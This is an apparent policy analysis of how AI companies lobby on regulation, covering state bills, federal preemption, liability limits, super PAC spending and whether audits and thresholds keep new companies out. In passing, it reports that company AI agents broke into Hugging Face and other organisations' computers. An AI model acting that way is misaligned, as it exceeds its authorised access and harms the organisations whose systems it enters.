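The three views lead to different predictions about how AI companies lobby. If regulation protects large companies from competitors, as Stigler's theory implies, those companies should ask for demanding licences and costly tests, and smaller companies and their investors should object. If regulation mainly makes the industry more secure, companies should ask for a light federal law that overrides state laws and limits their liability for harm they cause. If regulation imposes real limits, companies should resist it and try to delete the clauses that would change what they do.

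The last two predictions overlap, because a company that wants a light law will also fight a strict one. But if having no law at all were an option, a company looking for security should still prefer a light law, while a company that only wants freedom should prefer none.

### Calls for licences

Some of the best evidence for the competition view comes from May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away. Microsoft endorsed licensing the same month.

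Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying for lighter regulation in Europe. The draft AI Act placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *Time* published in June 2023, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. If OpenAI wanted costly rules to protect it from smaller rivals, it should have welcomed these duties, which would have fallen on the rivals too. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval to release a model.

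Anthropic's June 2026 framework is closer to what the competition view predicts, because it would let the government block a release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a well-funded newcomer with no sales could be covered because of its research spending. Anthropic (2026) said it was more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

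### What legislators took out of the drafts

The table lists the main deletions from three state bills and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the clauses that companies try to remove are better evidence than their speeches.

| Law | Earlier text | Final text | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | The state could seek penalties before any harm occurred | Penalties only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat | Anthropic |
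| California SB 1047 | A new state agency for frontier models | A board inside an existing agency | Anthropic, among others |
| California SB 53 | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No compulsory audits | Uncertain; business associations opposed the bill |
| New York RAISE Act | No release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | No such ban; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Governor Kathy Hochul, after industry lobbying |
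| EU AI Act | Every developer of a general-purpose model had to assess and reduce its risks | Only developers of the most powerful models must do so | France, Germany, Italy and some European developers |

In July 2024 Anthropic told Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, that it would support the bill if he changed it to punish developers for harm they caused instead of enforcing precautions in advance. Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic wanted within a month. He also replaced prosecution for perjury with civil penalties, and required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

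OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the amended bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI start-ups. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules. The companies had mostly complained that the bill required too much of them, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

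Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure. He dropped the bill's audit requirement shortly before the final vote, while business associations were still fighting the bill. Their opposition may have been the reason, but the link is much weaker than the one between Anthropic's letter and the changes to SB 1047. OpenAI wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. It got a small part of this, since the final law lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own.

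OpenAI later changed direction. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The next month Newsom signed two of the four California bills that OpenAI supported, SB 813 and a bill on AI auditors. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* quotes the company as saying that it had not previously endorsed some of the four but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

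New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul negotiated changes to it until December, using California's law as her model. The final version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was the clause most likely to restrict what companies could do. The sponsors won some terms stricter than California's. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state created an oversight office within its financial regulator.

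In Europe, newer companies did much of the lobbying. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The French start-up Mistral had hired Cédric O, a former minister, who lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company. Two experts independently raised his case with Wei, Ezell and colleagues for their 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* A third expert described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computation threshold so that fewer models counted as advanced.

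Mistral's campaign fits the competition view, according to which small companies resist costly rules. But the largest developers did not lobby for stricter ones. Between 2023 and 2025, most of the changes to these four measures made the rules lighter for the biggest companies. This is evidence against the idea that they wanted expensive rules to keep others out. However, legislators often ask for more than they expect to get, so a deleted clause may have been included only as something to concede.

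### What the studies of industry influence found

Wei and colleagues tried to learn how companies influence policy in private. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities and think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, participants mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss. Participants mentioned direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence through academics in ten.

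Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews dealt with the use of regulation against competitors. One of those experts thought AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet succeeded commercially. Another said entry barriers did not matter when a training run cost a billion dollars. A $10 million audit would add only 1% to that cost. But a former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law so that their competitors had to match them.

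Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it had. Their sample was small, partly chosen through personal referrals, and left out the people who did the lobbying. The study is also out of date. In early 2024, before large sums of AI money went into the 2026 elections, donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews.

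In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for 27 patterns of corporate capture in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. Attempts to control the public story were among the most common, and their leading themes were "regulation stifles innovation" and "red tape".

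The total has no denominator, so it does not measure how often companies accepted a rule or asked for a stricter one, and journalists are more likely to report a fight than a quiet agreement. Another of the most common patterns was evading existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law or interpreting it contentiously, which differs from lobbying over new safety rules. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* also says that the research cannot show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose influence.

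Written comments to regulators leave a more complete record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, very short comments and unusable material. They then used a language model to find every source the commenters cited.

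Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals, although earlier research had warned that companies might overwhelm officials with technical information. In a comment of average length, a business cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so companies may leave the formal argument to them. The researchers found no reliable difference in how often businesses and other groups cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more often.

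This makes it less likely that companies win in this forum by overwhelming regulators with studies. But a count of citations does not show what a commenter asked for or whether the agency agreed. The 709 business comments came from many kinds of companies, not only frontier developers. Tran and colleagues note that industry has large advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying and congressional testimony. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

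### Preemption

In 2025 much of the industry tried to get rid of state rules without accepting federal ones in their place. A company that simply wanted freedom from regulation would choose the same outcome. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal replacement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

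That defeat was consistent with earlier cases. Congress does not usually override state law without putting a federal rule in its place, according to a review of those cases by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, and when supporters of regulation are willing to compromise. Companies may therefore come to support a federal law because they have failed to avoid state ones.

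Recent negotiations in Congress look like such a compromise. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 as the product of months of talks between Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte, a Republican, had long sought a Democratic partner for a bill to override state AI laws. Trahan agreed to a bill that paired the override with federal safety rules, partly because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity.

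Companies now differ mainly over how much state power they want a federal law to remove. In its June framework, Anthropic accepted that Congress could override state safety laws if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. Amodei wanted the override to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. He went further in the November essay. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" on safety and that states should be free to adopt stricter rules in most areas.

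A company looking only for stability should not want this, because it could then face federal rules and stricter ones from California. The position fits the other two views better. Anthropic may believe the risks require stricter laws than Congress will pass, or it may expect to cope with a mixture of state laws more easily than its rivals. Because its position applies only "in most areas", it could also support preemption on particular points.

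OpenAI has said it will keep supporting state laws until Congress acts. Lehane calls this state-by-state route to national rules "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, mentions the phrase alongside the fact that OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that wants to override those laws.

### Liability

The companies disagree more sharply over liability. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit lawsuits over "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of $1 billion or more, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The bill would protect a developer that had published safety and transparency reports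 and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

SB 3444's protection is valuable to developers because it could cover negligence that falls short of recklessness. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and reckless if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it. Suppose a developer overlooks a weakness that a competent tester would have found, and a criminal uses the model to cause $2 billion of damage. A court applying ordinary negligence law might order the developer to pay much of that, but under SB 3444 the developer could owe nothing because it had not known about the weakness. It would also have less reason to look for weaknesses, since finding one and doing nothing could make it reckless.

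OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because companies would get nearly complete protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea behind it, arguing that companies should pay when they fail to exercise reasonable care and that complying with an AI law should not protect them.

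SB 3444 is close to what the stabilisation view predicts, since it combined light disclosure duties with protection from ruinous lawsuits. It would have helped developers most in the worst disasters, which are the most likely to bankrupt a company or frighten its investors.

| Company | Position on state laws | Position on liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federal law should set a minimum; states may go further in most areas | Keep existing liability; compliance is no defence |
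| OpenAI | Wants national rules; supports state laws until Congress acts | Supported the Illinois limits in April 2026 |
| Google | Asked the White House in March 2025 for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models | Argued in 2025 that developers often cannot see or control how customers use their models |
| Meta | Opposes a patchwork of state rules and funds candidates in state elections | Objected in 2024 to liability for what others do with openly released models |
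| Andreessen Horowitz | Wants federal law to override state rules on how companies develop models | Wants the law to punish harmful uses instead of regulating development |

### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also spent money to influence who would write the laws, mostly through super PACs, political groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Its donors include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Common Dreams article *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that Leading the Future's affiliated nonprofit opposes state regulation and supports a White House plan to override it.

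Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to one of its groups. That group has raised $80 million in total, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future had raised $125 million. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). On these figures, the groups that favour lighter rules had raised or planned to spend about $190 million, compared with $80 million raised by the main group that favours stricter rules.

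Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in spending by AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. Much of that money paid for opposing sides, although the paper treats it as one campaign for the industry's preferred policies.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's State Assembly and was running for Congress. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from election records that they spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Scripps News counted over $8 million spent against him by Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm. Unless Leading the Future's full total was much higher, Bores's supporters outspent it, but he still lost in June.

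Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that they discussed subjects such as jobs and immigration, a method the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. A victory for one of the group's candidates is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI laws. The group may be trying to influence politicians, who can see which positions attract money and which attract attacks.

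The AI groups spent less as the general election approached. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) adds, from the same analysis, that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left across its network. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Public records may also be incomplete, because Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

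### Do public statements match the lobbying?

Wei and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. OpenAI's record in 2023 fits this, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to introduce licensing while the company sought lighter rules in Europe.

In their memo of 30 November 2026, Brockman and Altman asked for shared limits on AI, but Brockman had also paid for the campaign against Bores. These actions appear to conflict, but they could be consistent if Brockman wants strict rules from Congress and objects only to separate state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that the groups' aims include blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

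But Bores was trying to move from the state legislature to Congress, where Bores would have voted on the federal rules that OpenAI says it wants. Someone who objected only to state laws had little reason to fear that move, except that Bores might vote against preempting those laws. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other state legislators or as opposition to strict rules at any level. However, Brockman's donations were personal and do not prove what OpenAI's own lobbyists asked for.

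Anthropic's spending matches its public statements more closely. It opposed the 2025 ban on state laws and funds a group that wants stricter rules. The group may not spend Anthropic's donations on elections, although receiving $40 million for other work lets a group spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network. However, Anthropic also helped weaken SB 1047 in 2024. Amodei later said that safety advocates had asked only for modest measures because nothing stronger seemed possible.

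Each view can explain why both companies asked for stricter rules in 2026. They had pulled ahead of most competitors, so costly rules would hurt them less than before. They were preparing to sell shares to the public soon after their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so they had more need to reassure investors. The break-ins were also evidence that the danger had grown. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because all three changes happened within a few months. Their lobbying on a bill that is close to passing would be more informative, especially if legislators offered to delete a costly duty and the companies asked them to keep it.

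### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tool

Companies can also accuse others of regulatory capture to defeat a rule they dislike. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some accusations because they seemed to serve the accuser's interests. They cited 2023 statements by Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture regulation. Meta released its models openly at the time and stood to gain if strict rules on such models failed.

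The charge of regulatory capture is useful because it appeals to people who distrust big business and would normally support regulation. They may turn against a law if they think a large company wrote it, even when other large companies are spending more to stop it. In the 2026 elections, the side that most often warned of capture had more than twice as much money as the main opposing group.

A company that would lose money under a rule has reason to allege regulatory capture whether or not the rule protects anyone, so the allegation alone is weak evidence, though it may still be true. It is more useful when the accuser names the clause that gives an unfair advantage. The American Conservative does this when it objects to evaluators with ties to Anthropic, and so does Sacks when he objects to fixed costs that only big laboratories can absorb.

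Legislators could test such objections by offering to fix the clause, for instance by having a public body choose the evaluators or by exempting small companies. Critics worried about regulatory capture should then object less, while those who want no law would find another reason to oppose it. Legislators could test Anthropic's support in the same way, by asking whether it would still back the law if it had no say in who inspected it.

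## Whether regulation keeps new companies out

When critics say a law protects large companies, legislators often respond by exempting small ones. Such an exemption can keep a small company profitable. Suppose every AI developer had to buy a $10 million audit each year. The audit would cost a company with sales of $50 million 20% of its revenue, but a company with sales of $50 billion only 0.02%. If both normally keep 15% of revenue as profit, the audit would turn the small company's $7.5 million profit into a $2.5 million loss, while the large company's $7.5 billion profit would hardly change.

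If the law exempts companies with revenue of up to $500 million, the small company pays nothing, but a company that grows past that threshold owes the full $10 million. With the same 15% margin, it earns $75 million at the threshold and $65 million just above it. Its profit does not return to $75 million until revenue reaches about $567 million.

The threshold thus moves the burden from start-ups to companies that are becoming serious competitors. It is hard to predict how many of them it would deter, but economists have measured the effects of comparable rules in other industries.

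### Data protection and small developers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits what companies can do with personal data and applies to small app developers as well as large ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but some 600,000 left around the time the law took effect. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

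The apps that left in the months around the change accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people missed them. The apps that were never released were a bigger loss. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently could not predict which apps would succeed, so the law deterred many that would have succeeded along with those that would have failed. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

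The study has no good comparison group, because the law affected developers worldwide. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Other evidence suggests that the law was responsible. Entry also fell by half in Apple's store, and apps that asked for sensitive data were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that didn't. In a survey of German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The law probably reduced entry, though by how much is less certain.

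GDPR also helped large companies by changing which suppliers websites chose. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after the law took effect, websites had cut their links to suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Websites may have thought that large suppliers had better products or were less likely to get them into legal trouble. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most suppliers lost it.

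By the end of 2018, websites were using as many suppliers as before GDPR, and the supplier market as a whole was no more concentrated, although advertising was still about 6% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about the law. Johnson and colleagues also point out that websites had been using more suppliers every year before GDPR. Even after the recovery, then, websites may have been using fewer suppliers than they would have without the law.

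Exempting small companies from audit rules would not remove the disadvantage those rules create for them. A hospital choosing between an audited AI model and an exempt start-up's unaudited one may prefer the audited model, because that choice will be easier to defend if something goes wrong. The start-up might then have to buy an audit that the law does not require.

### Approval for new drugs

Drug regulation provides more direct evidence that rules can hurt small companies and help large ones. American companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to prove that new drugs worked.

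Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced about 42 drugs based on new compounds each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He concluded that patients lost much more from the drop in new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Comparing the years before and after 1962 cannot rule out other causes, and the FDA argued that researchers had run out of promising ideas. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used British companies' research productivity as a benchmark to address this problem. FDA rules caused "devastating reductions" in small American companies' research productivity, while the largest companies apparently benefited because weaker competition increased their sales. The rules thus raised the costs of the large companies'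 rivals, whether or not the large companies had wanted that. The estimate depends on British trends being a fair guide to what would have happened in the United States without the rules.

*Peltzman Revisited* reports that after officials lowered the barriers to making generic drugs, which are cheap copies of existing medicines, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. The study found that easier copying discourages innovation, but that consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost.

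Drug approval is more like Amodei's proposed power to block a model than like California's SB 53, which requires no approval. But small drug companies needed the FDA's permission just as large ones did. The drug studies are therefore a better guide to an AI approval system that doesn't exempt small companies than to the laws now under discussion.

### Growing past a threshold

Under French labour law, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee, and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen) finds that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, and calls this drop an "innovation valley".

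Companies near the threshold might be unusual for other reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when demand rose in a company's export markets. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the lost innovation came from established companies innovating less once they had reached a certain size, and a smaller part from companies that never started.

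The rules discouraged only minor innovations, because companies pursuing major ones expected to grow far beyond 50 employees and were not deterred by the extra cost. By the same logic, an AI developer with a much better model would be unlikely to hold it back to avoid an audit. Fast growth also weakens the incentive to stay small. If the company in the opening example doubled its revenue every year, it would go from $500 million to $567 million in about two months. A specialist growing by 5% a year would take more than two years, and might well decide to stay small.

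### Where the AI thresholds fall

Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines its threshold of 10²⁵ operations with a test of either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Because dangerous models may need less computation in future, the framework suggests that the law might eventually judge models by what they can do.

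The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has three tiers of requirements. Under the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. "Very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period, also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier.

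The table shows how both proposals would apply to four invented companies. Each has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has had steady revenue and spending for three years.

| Company | AI revenue per year | AI spending per year | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | $100 million | Basic reports | Exempt |
| Research company with no sales | None | $4 billion | Basic reports | Covered |
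| Challenger | $600 million | $800 million | Safety framework and yearly audit | Covered |
| Market leader | $20 billion | $15 billion | All duties, including a licensed verifier | Covered |

A press release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill, quotes a co-sponsor as saying that the bill covers only a handful of companies and not start-ups. That is nearly right, but the lowest tier has no revenue test, so the start-up in the table would have to file the basic reports and could be liable for up to $1 million a day if it didn't.

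Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but considers the second row of the table a loophole. A company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything and still avoid the strictest duties. He would apply those duties to any developer that passed either the revenue test or the spending test. His change would make the law more expensive for the kind of newcomer best placed to challenge the leaders, but probably not by much. For a company that spends $4 billion a year, a $10 million audit would add 0.25% to its costs.

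The official in charge must review the thresholds every two years but can only raise them, so small companies can be confident that only Congress could extend the stricter duties to them. King thinks this is a weakness, because better algorithms could let someone build an equally dangerous model with less computation.

Large developers would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model. They would name their main owners, provide contact details and pay a fee. Unlike the Civil Aeronautics Board, the official could not turn a company away on the grounds that the market already had enough competitors.

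### A shortage of approved auditors

A law can restrict entry even if its thresholds are generous, because a company that grows past them has to find someone to assess it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, which specified how federal law would override state law in much more detail than who would do the assessments.

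Under the FRONTIER Act, a company has 90 days to hire a licensed verifier once it qualifies as a very large developer. When the system first starts, the bill delays this duty until a year after the government has licensed a verifier with room for a client. It has no similar extension for a company that qualifies later and finds every verifier busy. For example, if there were six verifiers, each with enough staff for one very large developer, and the six leading companies had hired them all, a seventh company would have none to hire.

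The fine could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is more than a fifth of the average yearly revenue of a company that has just reached $5 billion over three years. The government might choose not to sue a company that had tried to comply, but investors could not count on it.

The shortage of verifiers would also affect exempt companies. Investors value a start-up partly for what it could become, so they would pay less for one that might later be unable to find a verifier. High demand could also raise the price of ordinary audits. Some of the options in Anthropic's framework would make a shortage more serious, because an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer's evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access to do the job properly.

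The July bill in Congress would require fewer companies to use a licensed verifier than an earlier draft did. In June, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* described a version in which every large developer needed one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry objections to the audits in that version. Under the July bill, only very large developers need a licensed verifier, and other large developers can use any competent auditor with no financial interest in them.

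The bill also tries to attract new verifiers. Verifiers could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists and would be immune from almost all lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they assess. Immunity should encourage more firms to apply for licences, although it gives them less reason to be careful. King expects former AI engineers and insurance experts to set up verifiers. But the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, which could exclude some of the people who understand the models best.

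The GAO would report every year on how many verifiers there are, how much work they can take on and what stops new ones from entering. A report could reveal a shortage, but the bill calls for recommendations only on verifiers' independence. The first report would be due before any developer had to hire a verifier.

Anthropic's framework contains two ideas that could do more for newcomers. Officials could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, which would make it harder for leading developers to reserve the best ones. Developers could also pay for audits through a common fund. If the two companies in the opening example split their combined $20 million audit bill in proportion to revenue, the smaller one would pay about $20,000.

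### Compliance costs and the cost of computing power

How much audits deter new companies depends heavily on what the audits cost, and the $10 million used so far is an invented figure. Anthropic's contract with Accenture works out at $200 million a year, which suggests that thorough evaluation can cost much more. But that is what a rich company chose to spend on its own evaluation, and a smaller company might be able to satisfy a law for less.

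The two prices lead to very different conclusions. A company that has just become "large" under the FRONTIER Act has spent an average of about $333 million a year on AI development.

| Yearly cost of evaluation | Share of development spending, newly "large" company | Share of development spending, newly "very large" company |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 3% | 0.3% |
| $200 million | 60% | 6% |

A $10 million audit would keep out far fewer companies than the cost of computing power and researchers would. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed made the same argument. A $200 million audit would be a serious obstacle for a company that had only recently become large, but much less of one for a company that was already very large.

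Computing power also gets cheaper, while the price of an audit may not fall. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. After four years the run would cost $25 million, and a $10 million audit would have risen from 10% of the run's cost to 40%. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests would protect small companies from this, because a company that had spent only $25 million on AI would not have to undergo a yearly audit.

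### Open-weight models

A start-up can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and adapt the model for its own customers. This saves it the cost of training a model from scratch, which is most of the cost that keeps newcomers out. Limits on open-weight models could therefore hurt competition more than an audit fee would.

The FRONTIER Act does not ban open models, and its thresholds could favour companies that release them. A developer that gives its models away might earn less than $50 million in three years and so avoid the yearly audit, however much it spent. A developer that released the weights of a model it was already selling might have to publish a new report on the risks.

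The bill does not make clear whether a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, training it further to adapt it, becomes a frontier developer itself. It could, because the bill counts the computation used in the original training together with any later fine-tuning. The start-up would then have to file the basic reports even if it had spent very little on computing power.

An emergency order could also affect these start-ups. By default, the order would cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. A start-up that had downloaded the model independently might be free to keep using it, though many customers would leave once the government had declared the original an imminent danger.

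Anthropic's framework could be harder on developers that release open models. In extreme cases, an agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model it had already released, which is impossible once people have downloaded copies. Officials would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open models before release. Under the framework, a model's risk assessment also takes its safeguards into account, and users can often remove these from a downloaded model. Stricter treatment may be justified if the model is dangerous, but it would also remove a cheap starting point for new companies.

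The framework also calls on developers to watch for unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers could report these attempts, and how they prevent them, to the government and the other companies covered by the law. Anthropic presents this as a security measure, since a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But distillation is also a cheap way for a newcomer to catch up. Exempting small companies from audits would not help those that relied on distillation, because the leading developers would be working together to stop them.

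## Whether regulation reduces backlash and financial risk

A law protects AI companies from public anger only if people notice it, trust the companies more as a result, and stop asking for harsher measures, and if investors then decide that the danger has fallen. The effect can weaken at each step. Suppose 30% of voters hear about a law, 20% of those trust AI companies more because of it, and half of those stop supporting a ban. The law has then changed 3% of voters' minds about a ban (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5).

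A law could also reduce backlash by influencing a much smaller group, the campaigners and officials who follow AI policy more closely than most voters do. If they lose interest in a ban, it may never come to a vote.

### Whether milder measures weaken demand for stricter ones

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much harsher government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

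That last result matters for AI because a law can cover every frontier developer, not only those that sign a voluntary agreement. A modest statute might therefore calm people more than the White House Accord, with its six signatures. But researchers tell people in an experiment about the programme, whereas most voters would not notice it. News of a voluntary programme could also have the opposite effect outside the laboratory, by alerting people to a problem they had not thought about.

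Using a nationally representative American survey from 2023, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) links greater trust in AI companies to weaker support for restrictions on AI. This is only a correlation. People who dislike regulation in general may be more willing to trust companies, in which case raising their trust would not change their support for restrictions.

A June 2026 poll comes closer to the choice that legislators face. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of American voters supported banning data centres in their area. When the pollsters offered standards as an alternative, support for a ban fell to 38%, and only 6% wanted to allow data centres with no AI rules. The institute is an advocacy group, and almost any third option will draw some people away from the first two. Still, the 19-point fall suggests that many people who say they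 want a ban would accept standards instead.

The poll cannot show whether those people would be satisfied after a law passed, or would take the standards as a starting point and then ask for the ban.

### Whether oversight makes people trust AI

The clearest evidence that official approval raises trust comes from medicine. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary AI smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each patient compared 16 pairs of labels. The labels differed in eight ways, including whether they mentioned a regulator's approval.

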